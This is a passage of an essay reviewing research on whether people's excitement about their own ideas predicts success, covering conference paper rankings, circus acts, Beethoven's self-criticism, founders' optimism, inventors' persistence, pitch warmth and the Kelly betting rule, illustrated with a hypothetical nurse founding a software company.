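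According to Su and Su, the conference does not use these adjusted scores to decide which papers to accept. If they differ greatly from the originals, the organisers alert the person supervising the reviews, who can look at the reviews again or find another reviewer. The organisers don't say in the alert whether the author thought more or less of the paper than the reviewers did. Taking part is optional, and an author who ranks all her papers as equal leaves their scores unchanged.

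ICML received 26,600 valid submissions for 2026. In May of that year, Su and colleagues wrote that an experiment with the rankings was under way and that they expected to report findings later in the year. They had no results yet on the most important question, whether authors' rankings remain informative once the rankings have consequences.

Authors might not rank their own papers honestly, because of the Goodhart effect. Imagine that a conference adjusted review scores to agree with authors' rankings and accepted every paper with an adjusted score of at least 6. If an author had two papers with review scores of 8 and 5 and ranked them honestly, the conference would accept only the first. If she ranked the weaker paper higher, both scores would become 6.5 and both papers would get in. Authors might also favour a paper by a student who is about to look for a job. *You Are the Best Reviewer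 of Your Own Papers*, in which Weijie Su first proposed the mechanism in 2021, shows that authors do best by being honest, but only under certain assumptions. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) disputes the assumption that authors rank their papers only once, for a single conference. In practice they submit every year and can learn which rankings get their papers accepted.

Even when someone ranks her own plans privately, with no committee to influence, she may move her favourite to the top to protect it if the ranking will decide which plan she must give up.

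### Circus performers judging themselves and each other

The conference surveys asked authors only about their own work. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, compared how people judge their own ideas with how they judge other people's. He recruited 339 circus professionals and 150 people with no connection to the circus. Of the professionals, 177 created acts, 120 managed them and 42 did both.

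Each person watched ten short videos of acts. They estimated what percentage of the public would like each video, share it and go to see the act, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who’s the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. Performers who had submitted a video also forecast its success. Berg then showed the videos to 13,248 members of the public, who each watched one, rated it and could share it. Viewers could also give the performers part of their own small cash bonus, which served as a rough measure of what an audience might pay.

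Circus performers predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than managers did, while managers did no better overall than people from outside the circus. The excerpt from Adam Grant's book *Originals* in Writing for Your Life's *Run It By Your Peers* reports that performers judging each other were about twice as accurate as managers at predicting how often people would share a video. It also reports that managers were 56% more likely than performers to rank a strong, novel act at least five places too low among the ten.

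Creators lost this advantage when they judged their own acts, which they overrated. A lack of knowledge about the circus can't explain this, since the same people had judged their colleagues' acts well. The result fits the research on attachment to one's own work, but the optimizer's curse could also have contributed, because the performers had chosen which act to enter in the contest.

This finding is consistent with the one from ICML, because a performer who overrates all her acts might still know which is best.

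Berg attributes the creators' advantage to the work they do. Lee (2016) reports that most of the managers had once been creators themselves, so most had had the chance to develop good taste. In a follow-up experiment, Berg randomly assigned people either to think of new products or to list criteria for judging them, then asked everyone to rank four product ideas. Those who had thought of products were more likely to put the best idea first. But the best idea in the set was also highly novel, so the exercise may only have made people more favourable to novelty, which would have hurt them if the best idea had been conventional.

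Past success did not make creators better judges. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that those with a strong record were especially poor at assessing acts, probably because they were overconfident. Berg found that creators lost their advantage over managers when their own ideas were poor but had succeeded anyway. A performer who wins applause for a poor act learns the wrong lesson about which ideas are good.

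The study suggests that the nurse should ask people who have started other companies and have no stake in hers, because their enthusiasm for her idea would be better evidence than her own.

### Beethoven as a critic of his own music

Beethoven seems to have judged his own work well, and to have become better at it with experience. Kozbelt (2007), in *A quantitative analysis of Beethoven as self-critic*, collected Beethoven's comments on 70 of his compositions from letters and conversations, and compared them with three later measures of the works' success. The works Beethoven praised tended to be more successful, and his judgements were much more likely to be right as he grew older. When Beethoven compared several of his masterpieces, his judgements mostly matched those of later experts and the number of recordings.

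Kozbelt's study of Beethoven seems to conflict with Berg's view that experience in a field doesn't improve forecasts of new ideas and may make them worse. But Kozbelt tested whether Beethoven could tell his better works from his weaker ones, not whether he overrated all of them, as the circus performers did with their own acts.

Beethoven also had an advantage over most people with a new idea, because he was commenting on compositions, many of which he could have heard performed first. His praise may have helped some works become popular, since his admirers could read it. Kozbelt also chose him because he was a great composer, and a mediocre one who was equally sure of his favourites would have left few letters to study.

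### Choosing among rough ideas

Papers, acts and sonatas are finished work. There is less research on how well people choose among rough ideas when deciding what to start.

In *Discernment and Creativity* (2008), the psychologist Paul Silvia had 226 university students do four short creative tasks and then choose their most creative answers. Judges rated all the answers without knowing which ones the students had chosen. The choices agreed well with the ratings, especially among students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. In the brick experiment, by contrast, the strength of people's insights correlated only weakly with judges' scores. Perhaps people do better when they compare their ideas than when they rate how each one felt. But the judges, like the students, saw only a few words, and nobody tried to make anything from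 the ideas.

When people have to develop their ideas, their first choice may not turn out to be the best. In five experiments reported in *When Silver Is Gold* (2019), Berg gave people creative projects, such as inventing a new piece of fitness equipment (Medical Xpress, 2019). Each person came up with three initial ideas, ranked them by how creative they could become, and then developed them into final versions. The idea ranked second tended to turn out best.

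Random error can't explain why the second choice did better on average, because the favourite in the twenty-idea example still had more expected merit than the runner-up. Something that draws people to their first choice must also go with worse results. Berg calls this problem myopia, and found that people were better at picking their best idea when they thought about the ideas more abstractly. One possible reason is that an already clear and detailed idea is easy to like but leaves less room for improvement.

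Participants in these experiments had only three ideas and developed them briefly, so it would be a mistake to always pursue one's second choice. But the result gives the nurse a reason to spend a weekend developing her second-favourite idea before committing to her favourite.

### Excitement before and after an idea is carried out

Only one of these studies asked people to rate excitement itself. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) used 43 research ideas, 19 written by experts and 24 by an AI system. Reviewers had already rated the ideas from 1 to 10 on excitement and other qualities. The researchers recruited 43 people with research experience, let each choose a topic, and randomly assigned each person one idea on that topic. The participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated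 the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

This design comes close to measuring merit as defined earlier. The people doing the work had not thought of the ideas or chosen them, so they could not work harder on a favourite of their own. The reviewers had no ideas of their own at stake, so wishful thinking should have had less influence on their ratings.

| Ideas | Average excitement before | Average excitement after | Correlation | Range of plausible correlations |
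|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 by human experts | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 | −0.27 to 0.60 |
| 24 by AI | 5.7 | 3.9 | −0.32 | −0.64 to 0.09 |

The last column is a standard 95% interval, and in both rows it includes zero. The result for human ideas is consistent with no correlation, but also with the correlation of 0.5 in the twenty-idea example. Each idea had only a handful of reviewers, and their disagreements would make any real correlation look weaker. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the ideas current models produce.

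Neither row settles whether excitement about one idea predicts more than excitement about another. The averages are clearer evidence of a problem. Before anyone did the work, reviewers found the AI ideas more exciting than the human ones by about 1.2 points. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored about 0.6 points lower, although a difference of that size could be chance. A funder who backed the most exciting proposals would have chosen mostly AI ideas and gained nothing.

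The score is also an imperfect measure of how excited reviewers felt. On the form for the finished projects, the question "How exciting is this paper?" was followed by one about whether the work would be influential, so a reviewer could give an 8 to a paper on a subject that bored her.

The reviewers' comments help explain why their early scores were a poor guide. One reviewer was excited by a plan to have native speakers of several languages evaluate an AI system's answers. The person who carried out the project used an automatic evaluation instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer named this as a weakness. Six of the AI ideas had their human evaluations replaced in this way. Si and colleagues found that even without those six, scores still dropped significantly more for AI ideas than for human ones, so impractical plans were only a small part of the problem.

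More often, reviewers had assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but added that the method might not work at all. After the experiments were done, reviewers paid much more attention to whether the method beat simpler ones, whether the comparisons were fair and how much computing the method needed.

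Similarly, the nurse may be excited about how good the company would be if hospitals bought her software, without asking how likely that is.

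## Founders' enthusiasm and the results of their ventures

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans who had recently become business owners. In the spring of 1985, each owner rated how likely their business was to succeed, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and then did the same for "any business like yours".

| Odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
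|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Share of owners who said 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Share of owners who said 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

About two thirds of the owners gave their own business better odds than similar ones, and only 5% gave it worse odds. If they were typical of people with businesses like theirs, they can't have been right on average.

They may have been slightly better than typical, since all of them belonged to a small-business association and half had already lasted a year or more. But earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) cites later census data showing that more than half of the 510,654 American businesses founded in 1996 had failed six years later.

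The size of the owners' error is harder to determine because the survey didn't define success. An owner who sold her shop at a profit after three years would consider it a success, but some of the earlier studies would have counted it as a business that did not last. The comparison with similar businesses avoids this problem because each owner presumably used the same definition of success for both questions.

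Cooper and colleagues also checked whether owners with better prospects were more confident. They used nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience, partners and starting capital. Together, they explained 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave their own businesses. Owners who had been in business for 16 months or more were no more confident than those who had just started.

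This is only an indirect test of discrimination, because the researchers did not yet know how the businesses would turn out, and the earlier research on the nine characteristics was patchy. Differences in general cheerfulness could hide some real discrimination, as they did among the conference authors. Subtracting the odds each owner gave similar businesses from the odds they gave their own removes part of those differences. On this measure, owners who had been to college, worked in business or supervised staff did claim a larger advantage, by a third to half a point out of ten for each, but the nine characteristics explained only 2% of the variation.

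The owners had also already committed themselves when they answered. Half were working 60 hours a week or more, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it. They call the result "entrepreneurial euphoria", although they measured forecasts and did not ask how the owners felt. Similarly, the nurse's confidence a year after resigning would be a poor guide to how confident she was when she made the decision.

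### Inventors whom experts told to stop

Some Canadian inventors judged their own ideas and also had experts judge them. The Canadian Industrial Innovation Centre, which grew out of a programme at the University of Waterloo, charged inventors a fee to assess an invention on 37 factors such as demand, competition and production. In 1996 researchers at the university telephoned 1,095 inventors who had used the service between 1977 and 1993. The economist Thomas Åstebro analysed the survey, and Cummer (1998), who was the centre's chief executive, gives results from it in *Commercializing Inventions*.

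| The centre's advice | Inventors | Followed the advice | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the invention | 24 | 91% | 25% |
| Perhaps go ahead, after gathering more data | 45 | 83% | 11% |
| Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 204 | 79% | 16% |
| Doubtful, so don't develop it further | 657 | 49% | 4% |
| Stop | 163 | 59% | 2% |

The centre advised three quarters of the inventors against continuing, and about half of these inventors carried on anyway. Overall, 16% of the inventions with favourable reports reached the market, compared with 4% of the others.

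The advice partly caused this gap, since an invention can't sell if its inventor gives up on it. If every sale came from an inventor who carried on, about 20% of those who carried on with a favourable report reached the market, compared with about 7% of those who carried on against advice. By the odds rule given earlier, a favourable report had a ratio of about 1.9, enough to raise an inventor's chance from 12% to 20%. This ratio may understate how good the centre's judgement was, because the inventors who defied it may have been those with good reasons to. But a favourable report may also have helped inventors raise money, which would make the judgement look better than it was.

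Reports from specialists who assessed hundreds of inventions a year, and had no stake in any of them, only about doubled the odds. The nurse's excitement would have to be far more informative than those reports to raise her idea's chance of being good from one in ten to more than half.

Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, studied why so many inventors ignored the centre's advice. Of those it had told to stop, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. The inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident than the general population, but only optimism was associated with persistence. After being told to stop, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and someone who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000.

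Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, adds that inventors who had already put in more time were more likely to discount advice to stop. This fits the research on people's attachment to things they have made. But nobody assigned the inventors' costs at random, and an invention that took $10,000 to begin may simply have been expensive to continue.

Åstebro and colleagues say that follow-up data showed little or no value from the extra effort. Returns were also poor among inventors generally. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) found that 75 of 1,091 inventions had reached the market and that 60% of those lost money, so at most about 30 made any. Six returned more than 1,400%, which raised the average return for the whole set to 11.4%, still below the long-run return on early-stage venture capital funds.

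Inventors who persist on these terms may have misjudged the odds, or they may like risk or a small chance of an enormous prize, as Åstebro acknowledges in his paper's subtitle. Their losses alone can't show which, because someone who buys a lottery ticket knowing the odds will lose as often as someone who feels sure of winning. The link between optimism and spending suggests that beliefs played some part, but the optimism measured was a general tendency to expect good things. The surveys did not compare how excited an inventor was about a good invention and a bad one.

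### Optimists who leave their jobs

Cooper and colleagues could not tell whether optimistic people start businesses or whether starting one makes people optimistic. LSE's *Self employment attracts the optimist* (2017) explains how to separate the two. People who have made the bold decision to become self-employed are tempted to justify it by being confident, so the researchers looked at what the same people had expected when they were still employees.

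Dawson and colleagues applied this design to 18 years of the British survey, measuring optimism as forecast earnings minus the earnings that followed. Among people who later ran their own businesses, those with above-average optimism as employees earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism, after adjusting for their earnings as employees. Among people who stayed employees, the optimists earned more.

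The second result makes it unlikely that optimists are just less able. Puri and Robinson found in *Optimism and Economic Choice* that more optimistic people generally work harder, so laziness is an unlikely explanation too. Dawson and colleagues conclude that mistaken expectations lead people into businesses they should not have started. They also found that people who later divorced had already been financial optimists, and they take this as a sign that their measure captures a lasting trait associated with rash decisions.

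An invented example shows how the decision to start a business could by itself lower optimists' earnings. Suppose everyone has a job paying £30,000 and one business idea, and the ideas' true earnings are spread evenly between £0 and £60,000. Optimists overrate their ideas by £10,000, so they leave their jobs for any idea that would really earn more than £20,000. Pessimists underrate theirs by £10,000, so they leave only for ideas that would earn more than £40,000. The optimists who leave earn £40,000 on average, 20% less than the £50,000 earned by the pessimists who leave, even though both groups run their businesses equally well. The winner's curse could lower results further, even for people whose estimates are right on average.

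A quarter of the optimists who left their jobs would have been better off staying. The pessimists in this example also lose money, because they turn down every idea worth between £30,000 and £40,000. Their mistakes cost them as much as the optimists' mistakes do, but those losses don't appear in founders' earnings. The real study's comparison of founders' earnings leaves out the good businesses that pessimists never started, so it doesn't establish the claim in the University of Bath's headline announcing the study, which began "It pays to be pessimistic".

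Founders' optimism may also harm other people. *Can Optimism Solve the Entrepreneurial Earnings Puzzle?* (Santos Pinto, Dell'Era and Opromolla, 2023) models an economy in which some people overrate their ability to run a business. In the model, these people compete for staff and equipment, which raises prices for everyone and lowers total output. With the model fitted to British data, optimism accounted for more than half of the puzzle of why so many people run businesses for such low returns.

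None of this measures excitement about an idea. If the nurse knows that she usually expects more money than she gets, she has a reason to lower her forecast for the company, but this doesn't help her work out which of her ideas is best.

### Passionate pitches

Many investors say that passion is among the first things they look for in founders. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, tested whether looking for it helps them choose. They collected videos that founders recorded when applying to accelerators, which are programmes that give young companies a small investment and help them develop. The working-paper version covers 1,139 videos from 2010 to 2019, most of them sent to Y Combinator. Half of the videos lasted 68 seconds or less.

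Software scored each speaker's facial expressions ten times a second, along with tone of voice and choice of words. Hu and Ma combined the scores into one measure of how positive, passionate and warm a pitch was. This measure depends mostly on how energetic and pleasant the voice sounds and very little on smiling. When people compared pairs of videos, they picked the same one as the software 89.5% of the time.

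The accelerators funded 8.5% of applicants. A pitch that was one standard deviation more positive was 3 percentage points more likely to be funded, an increase of about 35%. Founders' education and experience explained little of this difference, which was still 2.6 points after Hu and Ma controlled for them. The accelerators funded 12.3% of applicants in the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% in the least positive fifth. Teams that used more words about their own ability and competitiveness were less likely to get funding.

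Positivity also mattered more for all-female teams than for all-male teams. In separate analyses, the same increase went with a chance of funding that was 17 points higher for the women and 1.8 points higher for the men. When Hu and Ma analysed both kinds of team together, the figures were 7.7 and 1.8 points, and the difference was statistically weaker. In mixed teams, only the men's delivery seemed to count, although that sample was small.

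Among startups that had raised early funding by 2017, those with more positive founders did worse afterwards, which is evidence against positivity being a sign of a good company. Each standard deviation of positivity went with a 9-percentage-point lower chance of raising further venture capital, a 4-point lower chance of still having a working website in July 2019, and roughly 15% fewer employees. These results come from between 132 and 174 companies, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

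The videos show the enthusiasm a founder displays, which she can rehearse and re-record until it looks right. The student pitch competition suggested that this may be a poor guide to what she feels. Hu and Ma's findings are therefore evidence about how to judge other people's pitches, not about how far to trust one's own excitement.

### Lowering the bar for a warm pitch

Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for founders with positive pitches, so weaker companies get funded. They don't conclude from these results that passionate founders run worse companies.

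Suppose 100 founders send an investor warm pitches and another 100 send flat ones. Strong companies have a 50% chance of success, middling ones 30% and weak ones 5%. The investor likes warmth, so she backs every strong or middling company with a warm pitch, but only the strong ones with a flat pitch.

| | Warm pitches | Flat pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong companies | 15 | 10 |
| Middling companies | 25 | 20 |
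| Weak companies | 60 | 70 |
| Expected successes if all 100 got funding | 18 | 14.5 |
| Companies that get funding | 40 | 10 |
| Success rate among those | 37.5% | 50% |

In this example, founders with warm pitches have better companies on average. But among funded companies, theirs do worse because the investor funded 25 middling ones. If both columns had contained the same mix of 10 strong and 20 middling companies, the success rate for funded companies with warm pitches would have been 37%.

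A poor record among funded companies could therefore occur whether warmth is a good sign, a bad sign or no sign at all among applicants. Finding out which would require funding applicants at random or following the ones that investors rejected. The record does suggest that investors gave warmth too much weight.

Even that conclusion requires an assumption about how quality varies within the two groups. If a few founders with flat pitches had brilliant companies and no founders with warm pitches did, the funded companies with flat pitches could do better on average even if every founder had to meet the same standard. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their interpretation depends on such assumptions.

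The nurse could treat her own ideas the way the investor treats applicants. If she spends a month checking a dull project before starting it but only a weekend checking an exciting one, her exciting projects will tend to do worse. She might then decide that excitement is a warning sign, when those projects did worse because she had checked them less.

### Why positive pitches persuade

Investors might favour a warm founder because they think her company will do better, or because they would enjoy working with her. In an experiment to separate these reasons, Hu and Ma showed 102 management students at Yale ten pitches each, and asked whether they would invest and how likely each company was to survive for three years after getting funding. The students earned course credit for backing successful companies and for accurate forecasts.

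For each standard deviation increase in positivity, the students' estimates of a company's chance of survival rose by 2 percentage points, from an average of 31%. Among the companies in the experiment that had actually obtained funding, the survival rate fell by 11.7 points for the same increase in positivity. Hu and Ma add the two figures to get an error of 13.7 points. When students thought two companies were equally likely to survive, they preferred to invest in the warmer one, which Hu and Ma attribute to taste.

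They then calculate how much each reason raised the chance that a student would invest:

mistaken beliefs: 0.137 × 2.208 = 0.302

taste: 0.067

The figure of 2.208 measures how strongly the decision to invest depended on the student's estimate of survival. Mistaken beliefs account for 0.302 of the 0.369 total, or 82%, and taste accounts for the other 18%.

Most of the 82% comes from the companies' record, not from the students' estimates, which moved by only 2 points. That record covers companies that investors had already chosen, perhaps with a lower bar for warm pitches. An investor looking at a new applicant needs to know how the company would do if she backed it, which can differ from the record, as in the table of warm and flat pitches. If positivity had no link with survival among all applicants, the students' error would be 2 points, and mistaken beliefs would contribute 0.020 × 2.208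 = 0.044, or 40% of the new total. If positive founders had slightly better companies, the students might have made no mistake.

The experiment supports the claim that a warm pitch makes people expect more of a company, but the 82% figure is much less certain than it looks. Hu and Ma point out that real investors, unlike the students, could end up working with the founders, so taste may matter more to investors.

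### Rare large successes

Research on angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, is more favourable to judging founders by feel. Laura Huang and Jone Pearce (2015), in *Managing the Unknowable*, found that angels combine formal analysis with a "gut feel" that is largely about the founder, and usually follow their gut feel when the two conflict. Angels expect to lose their whole stake in most companies and hope for a few extraordinary returns. Their assessments of founders predicted which companies would be extraordinarily profitable four years later.

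This doesn't contradict Hu and Ma, who measured survival, jobs and further funding. Few of the companies they studied were old enough to have been sold or listed on a stock exchange. When Hu and Ma looked at the top tenth of companies by funding or employment, the link with positivity was either negative or too noisy to interpret. If one funded startup in a hundred becomes enormous, a sample of 174 will contain about two, which is too few to show what their founders have in common.

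A feeling could be a poor guide to survival and still help to find the largest successes. Suppose an investor backs 100 companies on analysis, and 40 survive, each worth £1 million. She backs another 100 on gut feel, and only 20 survive, but one is worth £100 million and the other 19 are worth £1 million each. The second set has half the survival rate but is worth £119 million, about three times the first set's £40 million.

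The second set is much less attractive to the nurse, who has one company. She would have an 80% chance of ending up with nothing and a 1% chance of a fortune. Åstebro and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Hall and Woodward's study of American startups backed by venture capitalists. The founders' shares were worth nothing in almost three quarters of the companies but averaged $5.8 million across all of them. Hall and Woodward calculated that someone with an ordinary dislike of risk should turn down such a gamble.

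An angel's gut feel also differs from a founder's excitement. Angels compare many founders, have no special attachment to any one idea, and may be responding more to how a founder handles a hard question than to how keen she looks. Huang and Pearce's result gives the nurse a reason to care what an experienced angel thinks of her, but much less reason to trust her own feeling about the company.

### Passion for the work and success

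Research on entrepreneurial passion comes closer to measuring felt excitement than the studies of forecasts or videos, because founders report their own feelings. In *The Relationship of Entrepreneurial Traits, Skill, and Motivation to Subsequent Venture Growth* (2004), Robert Baum and Edwin Locke followed 229 founders who ran firms in a single industry. Passion for the work was linked to faster growth over the next six years, but only indirectly. Passionate founders tended to set higher goals, have more confidence in their abilities and communicate a clearer vision, and all three were directly linked to growth.

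If passion led to growth by changing what founders did, the growth is not evidence of merit as defined earlier. Baum and Locke also began with people who were already running firms, which excluded founders who had loved the work just as much but had gone out of business. The study therefore can't show how often passion goes with failure.

Persistence is even harder to interpret as a sign of a good idea. A passionate founder may keep going through a bad year and succeed, but nearly all the Canadian inventors who carried on against advice failed to reach the market.

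Passion can also be a result of progress. In *"I Put in Effort, Therefore I Am Passionate"*, Michael Gielnik and colleagues (2015) surveyed founders every week for eight weeks. Founders' effort in one week predicted a later rise in passion, but their passion did not predict a later rise in effort. In an experiment, people became more passionate when their effort produced progress on a venture they had chosen freely. So if a survey finds that the founders of growing firms are passionate, the growth may have caused the passion.

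All these studies of passion measure how founders feel about their work or their venture, and none compares how the same founder felt about several ideas before choosing one. If the nurse's excitement rises after a hospital agrees to pay for a trial, the agreement is good evidence for the company, but she shouldn't count the extra excitement as a second piece of evidence.

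## Whether enthusiasm is worth having even when it is poor evidence

Excitement might help the nurse's company even if it is no evidence that her idea is good. An excited founder may work longer hours and be quicker to phone the next hospital after one turns her down. Excitement would then be a cause of success, so she would have a reason to want it even if it couldn't help her choose between ideas.

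People sometimes defend their enthusiasm as evidence by arguing that it is useful. If a friend asks a nurse why she thinks hospitals will buy her software, she may reply that founders have to believe in their companies. That may be a good reason for her to feel confident, but it gives her friend no reason to expect sales.

Some argue that founders need enthusiasm because hard projects take persistence, which excitement sustains and an accurate view of the odds would weaken. The evidence on founders and inventors is mixed. Optimistic Canadian inventors persisted longer after experts told them to stop, but the extra effort had little or no value. In Gielnik's weekly surveys, founders' passion did not predict a later rise in effort.

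Persistence also helps some ideas much more than others. Suppose it raises a good idea's chance of success from 40% to 60%, and a bad idea's from 1% to 2%. If one idea in ten is good, nine out of ten persistent founders will spend extra years on a bad idea to raise its chance of success by one percentage point.

### Confidence as a remedy for weak willpower

The most careful defence of confidence comes from the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*. In their model, a person plans a task, later decides whether to make the effort, and later still gets a reward if she succeeds. Her willpower is imperfect, so when the time comes to work, the effort looms too large beside the distant reward. Leaving out ordinary discounting of the future, the two decisions are:

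worth doing, as judged in advance: chance × reward > cost

what she does when the time comes: β × chance × reward > cost

Here β is between 0 and 1, and a lower β means weaker willpower. If the reward is 100, the cost is 10 and β is 0.5, the task is worth doing whenever the chance of success is above 10%, but she will do it only if she believes the chance is above 20%. If the true chance is 15%, she would give up on a worthwhile task if her belief were accurate, but overconfidence could lead her to do it. The same overconfidence would lead her to waste her effort if the true chance were 5%.

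She may therefore be better off not knowing her chances. Suppose they are equally likely to be 8%, 15% or 55%. If she doesn't find out which, she acts on the average of 26% and makes the effort, for an average gain of 26 − 10 = 16. If she finds out, she works only when the chance is 55%, and her average gain is a third of 45, or 15. But if the lowest possibility is 2% instead of 8%, she gains an average of only 14 without knowing and still gains 15 if she knows. With perfect willpower she would gain 16.7 from knowing in either case, because she would also work when the chance was 15%.

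In the model, confidence therefore helps someone whose main problem is giving up too soon. Bénabou and Tirole also quote a review which found that people with high self-esteem persevere more after failure, but may show "nonproductive persistence at insoluble tasks". A person who habitually forgets bad news also can't fully enjoy her good news, because she has reason to suspect she has forgotten some bad news.

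Bénabou and Tirole model confidence, which is a belief. Excitement could also work by making the work more pleasant. If the nurse enjoys her evenings of programming so much that their cost falls from 10 to 5, she will do the work whenever she believes the chance is above 10%. If the true chance is 15%, she no longer needs to overestimate it to keep going.

### Positive illusions and naive founders

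Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown made a broader case for false beliefs in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988). They argued that most people have an inflated view of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic, and that these illusions help them be happy and work productively.

Later research gives less support to the claim about work. *Positive Illusions About the Self* (Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer, 2001) followed students through college. Those who overrated their academic ability on arrival did not get better grades and were no more likely to graduate. Their self-esteem and engagement with their studies fell over time.

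Julia Galef, co-founder of a non-profit that teaches reasoning, criticises this kind of research in *The Scout Mindset* (2021), a book about wanting to see things as they are. One problem, Bates explains in a post about the book, is that some studies count positive beliefs as illusions. People who say they never get angry are classed as deceiving themselves, although some may just be calm. According to Foley, in *Julia Galef's "The Scout Mindset"*, Galef found similar flaws in some of the papers that supported her own view.

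Many founders who succeed with a difficult technology say they would never have begun if they had known how hard it would be. By the time they understood the difficulties, they say, they had invested too much to stop. On this view, their illusions were useful, because a sober review at the start would have stopped companies that a determined team could make work.

But a founder who says this may be imagining that she knew about the difficulties and not about the eventual success. Knowing about both might not have stopped her. If it would have, the company was probably not worth it to her, even though it succeeded. Founders who were just as naive and failed also have fewer occasions to tell their story.

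Her company might still have been good for everyone else. The economic historian John Nye argued in 1991 that successful entrepreneurs are often "lucky fools" who overestimated their odds and happened to win. Their winnings don't cover the losses of those who failed, but the public gains new products and jobs. In the model by Santos Pinto and colleagues, however, overoptimistic founders lower total output. Even if Nye is right, his argument is a reason for governments to welcome naive founders, not for the nurse to become one.

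### Long shots with honest odds

Galef's main reply is that people can work hard on something they expect to fail. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), she calls the opposing view the "self-belief model" of motivation and offers Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk as counterexamples. Bezos estimated that about 10% of internet start-ups succeeded, but gave Amazon a 30% chance because he thought he was talented and had a good idea. Musk has often said that he gave Tesla and SpaceX low odds of success, which he put at "maybe 10%" in Stanford eCorner's *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (2015). When SpaceX's shares began trading in June 2026, he said the company had started with "less than a 10% chance" (Popa, 2026, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*).

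Such a bet can make sense because of the size of the prize. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of gaining 30 times the stake and a 90% chance of losing the stake. Its expected value, in units of the stake, is

0.10 × 30 − 0.90 × 1 = 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1

The founder can expect to fail and still have a good reason to try, because the bet breaks even at a 1 in 31 chance of success.

This removes the need to believe in success, but it makes accuracy about small chances more important. If the nurse's excitement has turned a true chance of 3% into an estimate of 10%, a bet that looks excellent loses slightly on average. Her excitement may also have inflated her estimate of the prize. If the true chance is 5% and the true prize is 15 times the stake, the expected value is −0.2 times the stake, even though each of her estimates was only twice the true value.

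The examples of Bezos and Musk show that a person can found a great company without being sure of success. They are weaker evidence that most people could work this way. Musk gave his odds in interviews after both companies had survived, when modest odds make the achievement look greater. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, suggests that Musk must have been underconfident, because two independent 10% chances would both succeed only one time in a hundred. But if a thousand people each founded two such companies, about ten would succeed twice, and interviewers would seek out those ten.

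A reader of Noahpinion's interview *Julia Galef* objected that most people find it much harder to get motivated for a long shot than to fool themselves about the odds. As a graduate student in mathematics, he had loved the subject but found it dispiriting to try proof after proof that probably wouldn't work. Galef responds to this kind of worry by saying that the overall odds matter mostly when someone is deciding whether to take a risk or looking back on one. Day to day, nearer goals motivate people, such as shipping a product on Friday. The nurse can care a great deal about fixing tomorrow's roster without having an opinion about her company's chances.

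Honesty about the odds can also put investors off. Bezos told potential investors that there was a 70% chance they would lose their money, and about 40 of the 60 he met turned him down, according to *‘I had to take 60 meetings’* (Smith, 2025). He now thinks the warning may have been "a little naive", but also that the real odds were probably worse. Galef argues that founders can persuade people with a self-assured manner while being open about uncertainty. The research on warm pitches is consistent with that, since investors responded mostly to how energetic and pleasant a voice sounded.

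### Good bets that end in ruin

Expected value is an average over many tries, and a founder may get only a few. If each company has a 10% chance of success, someone who backs twenty has an 88% chance of at least one success, while someone who starts three has a 27% chance. Galef and Greenberg suggest that people treat the bets they make over a lifetime as a portfolio, which is reasonable as long as each failure leaves enough money, health and goodwill for another attempt.

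How much a person stakes therefore matters as much as whether the bet is favourable. The table shows what happens when someone makes the same bet, a 10% chance of gaining 30 times the stake, many times and stakes a fixed share of her savings each time.

| Share of savings staked each time | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth of savings per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 42% | −0.6% |
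| 50% | 105% | −29% |
| 100% | 210% | Ruin |

The averages in the middle column rise with the stake because a few people become very rich, but nearly everyone who keeps staking 20% or more ends up poorer. In 1956 John Kelly published a formula for the stake that makes savings grow fastest in the long run. It is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing divided by the prize. Here that gives 0.10 − 0.90 ÷ 30 = 0.07, or 7% of savings.

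The nurse can't limit her stake to 7% of everything she has if starting the company requires her to resign. But she can often make the first stake smaller, for example by keeping her job and trying the software on one ward. Enthusiasm is dangerous here because it makes a large stake feel like a sign of commitment.

Stakes can also grow after the decision. In the podcast, Galef says Musk judged at the start that failure would not ruin him. But by the end of 2008, three SpaceX rockets had failed, the company had money for only one more launch, and Tesla's funding round had collapsed. Steve Jurvetson, an investor in his companies, tells Stanford eCorner that Musk was willing to go "net negative" on his net worth to save Tesla. The fourth launch worked, and Tesla's funding closed on Christmas Eve. A founder who made the same choice but whose fourth rocket exploded would have lost far more than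 she first agreed to risk, which is one reason to set a stopping condition in advance.

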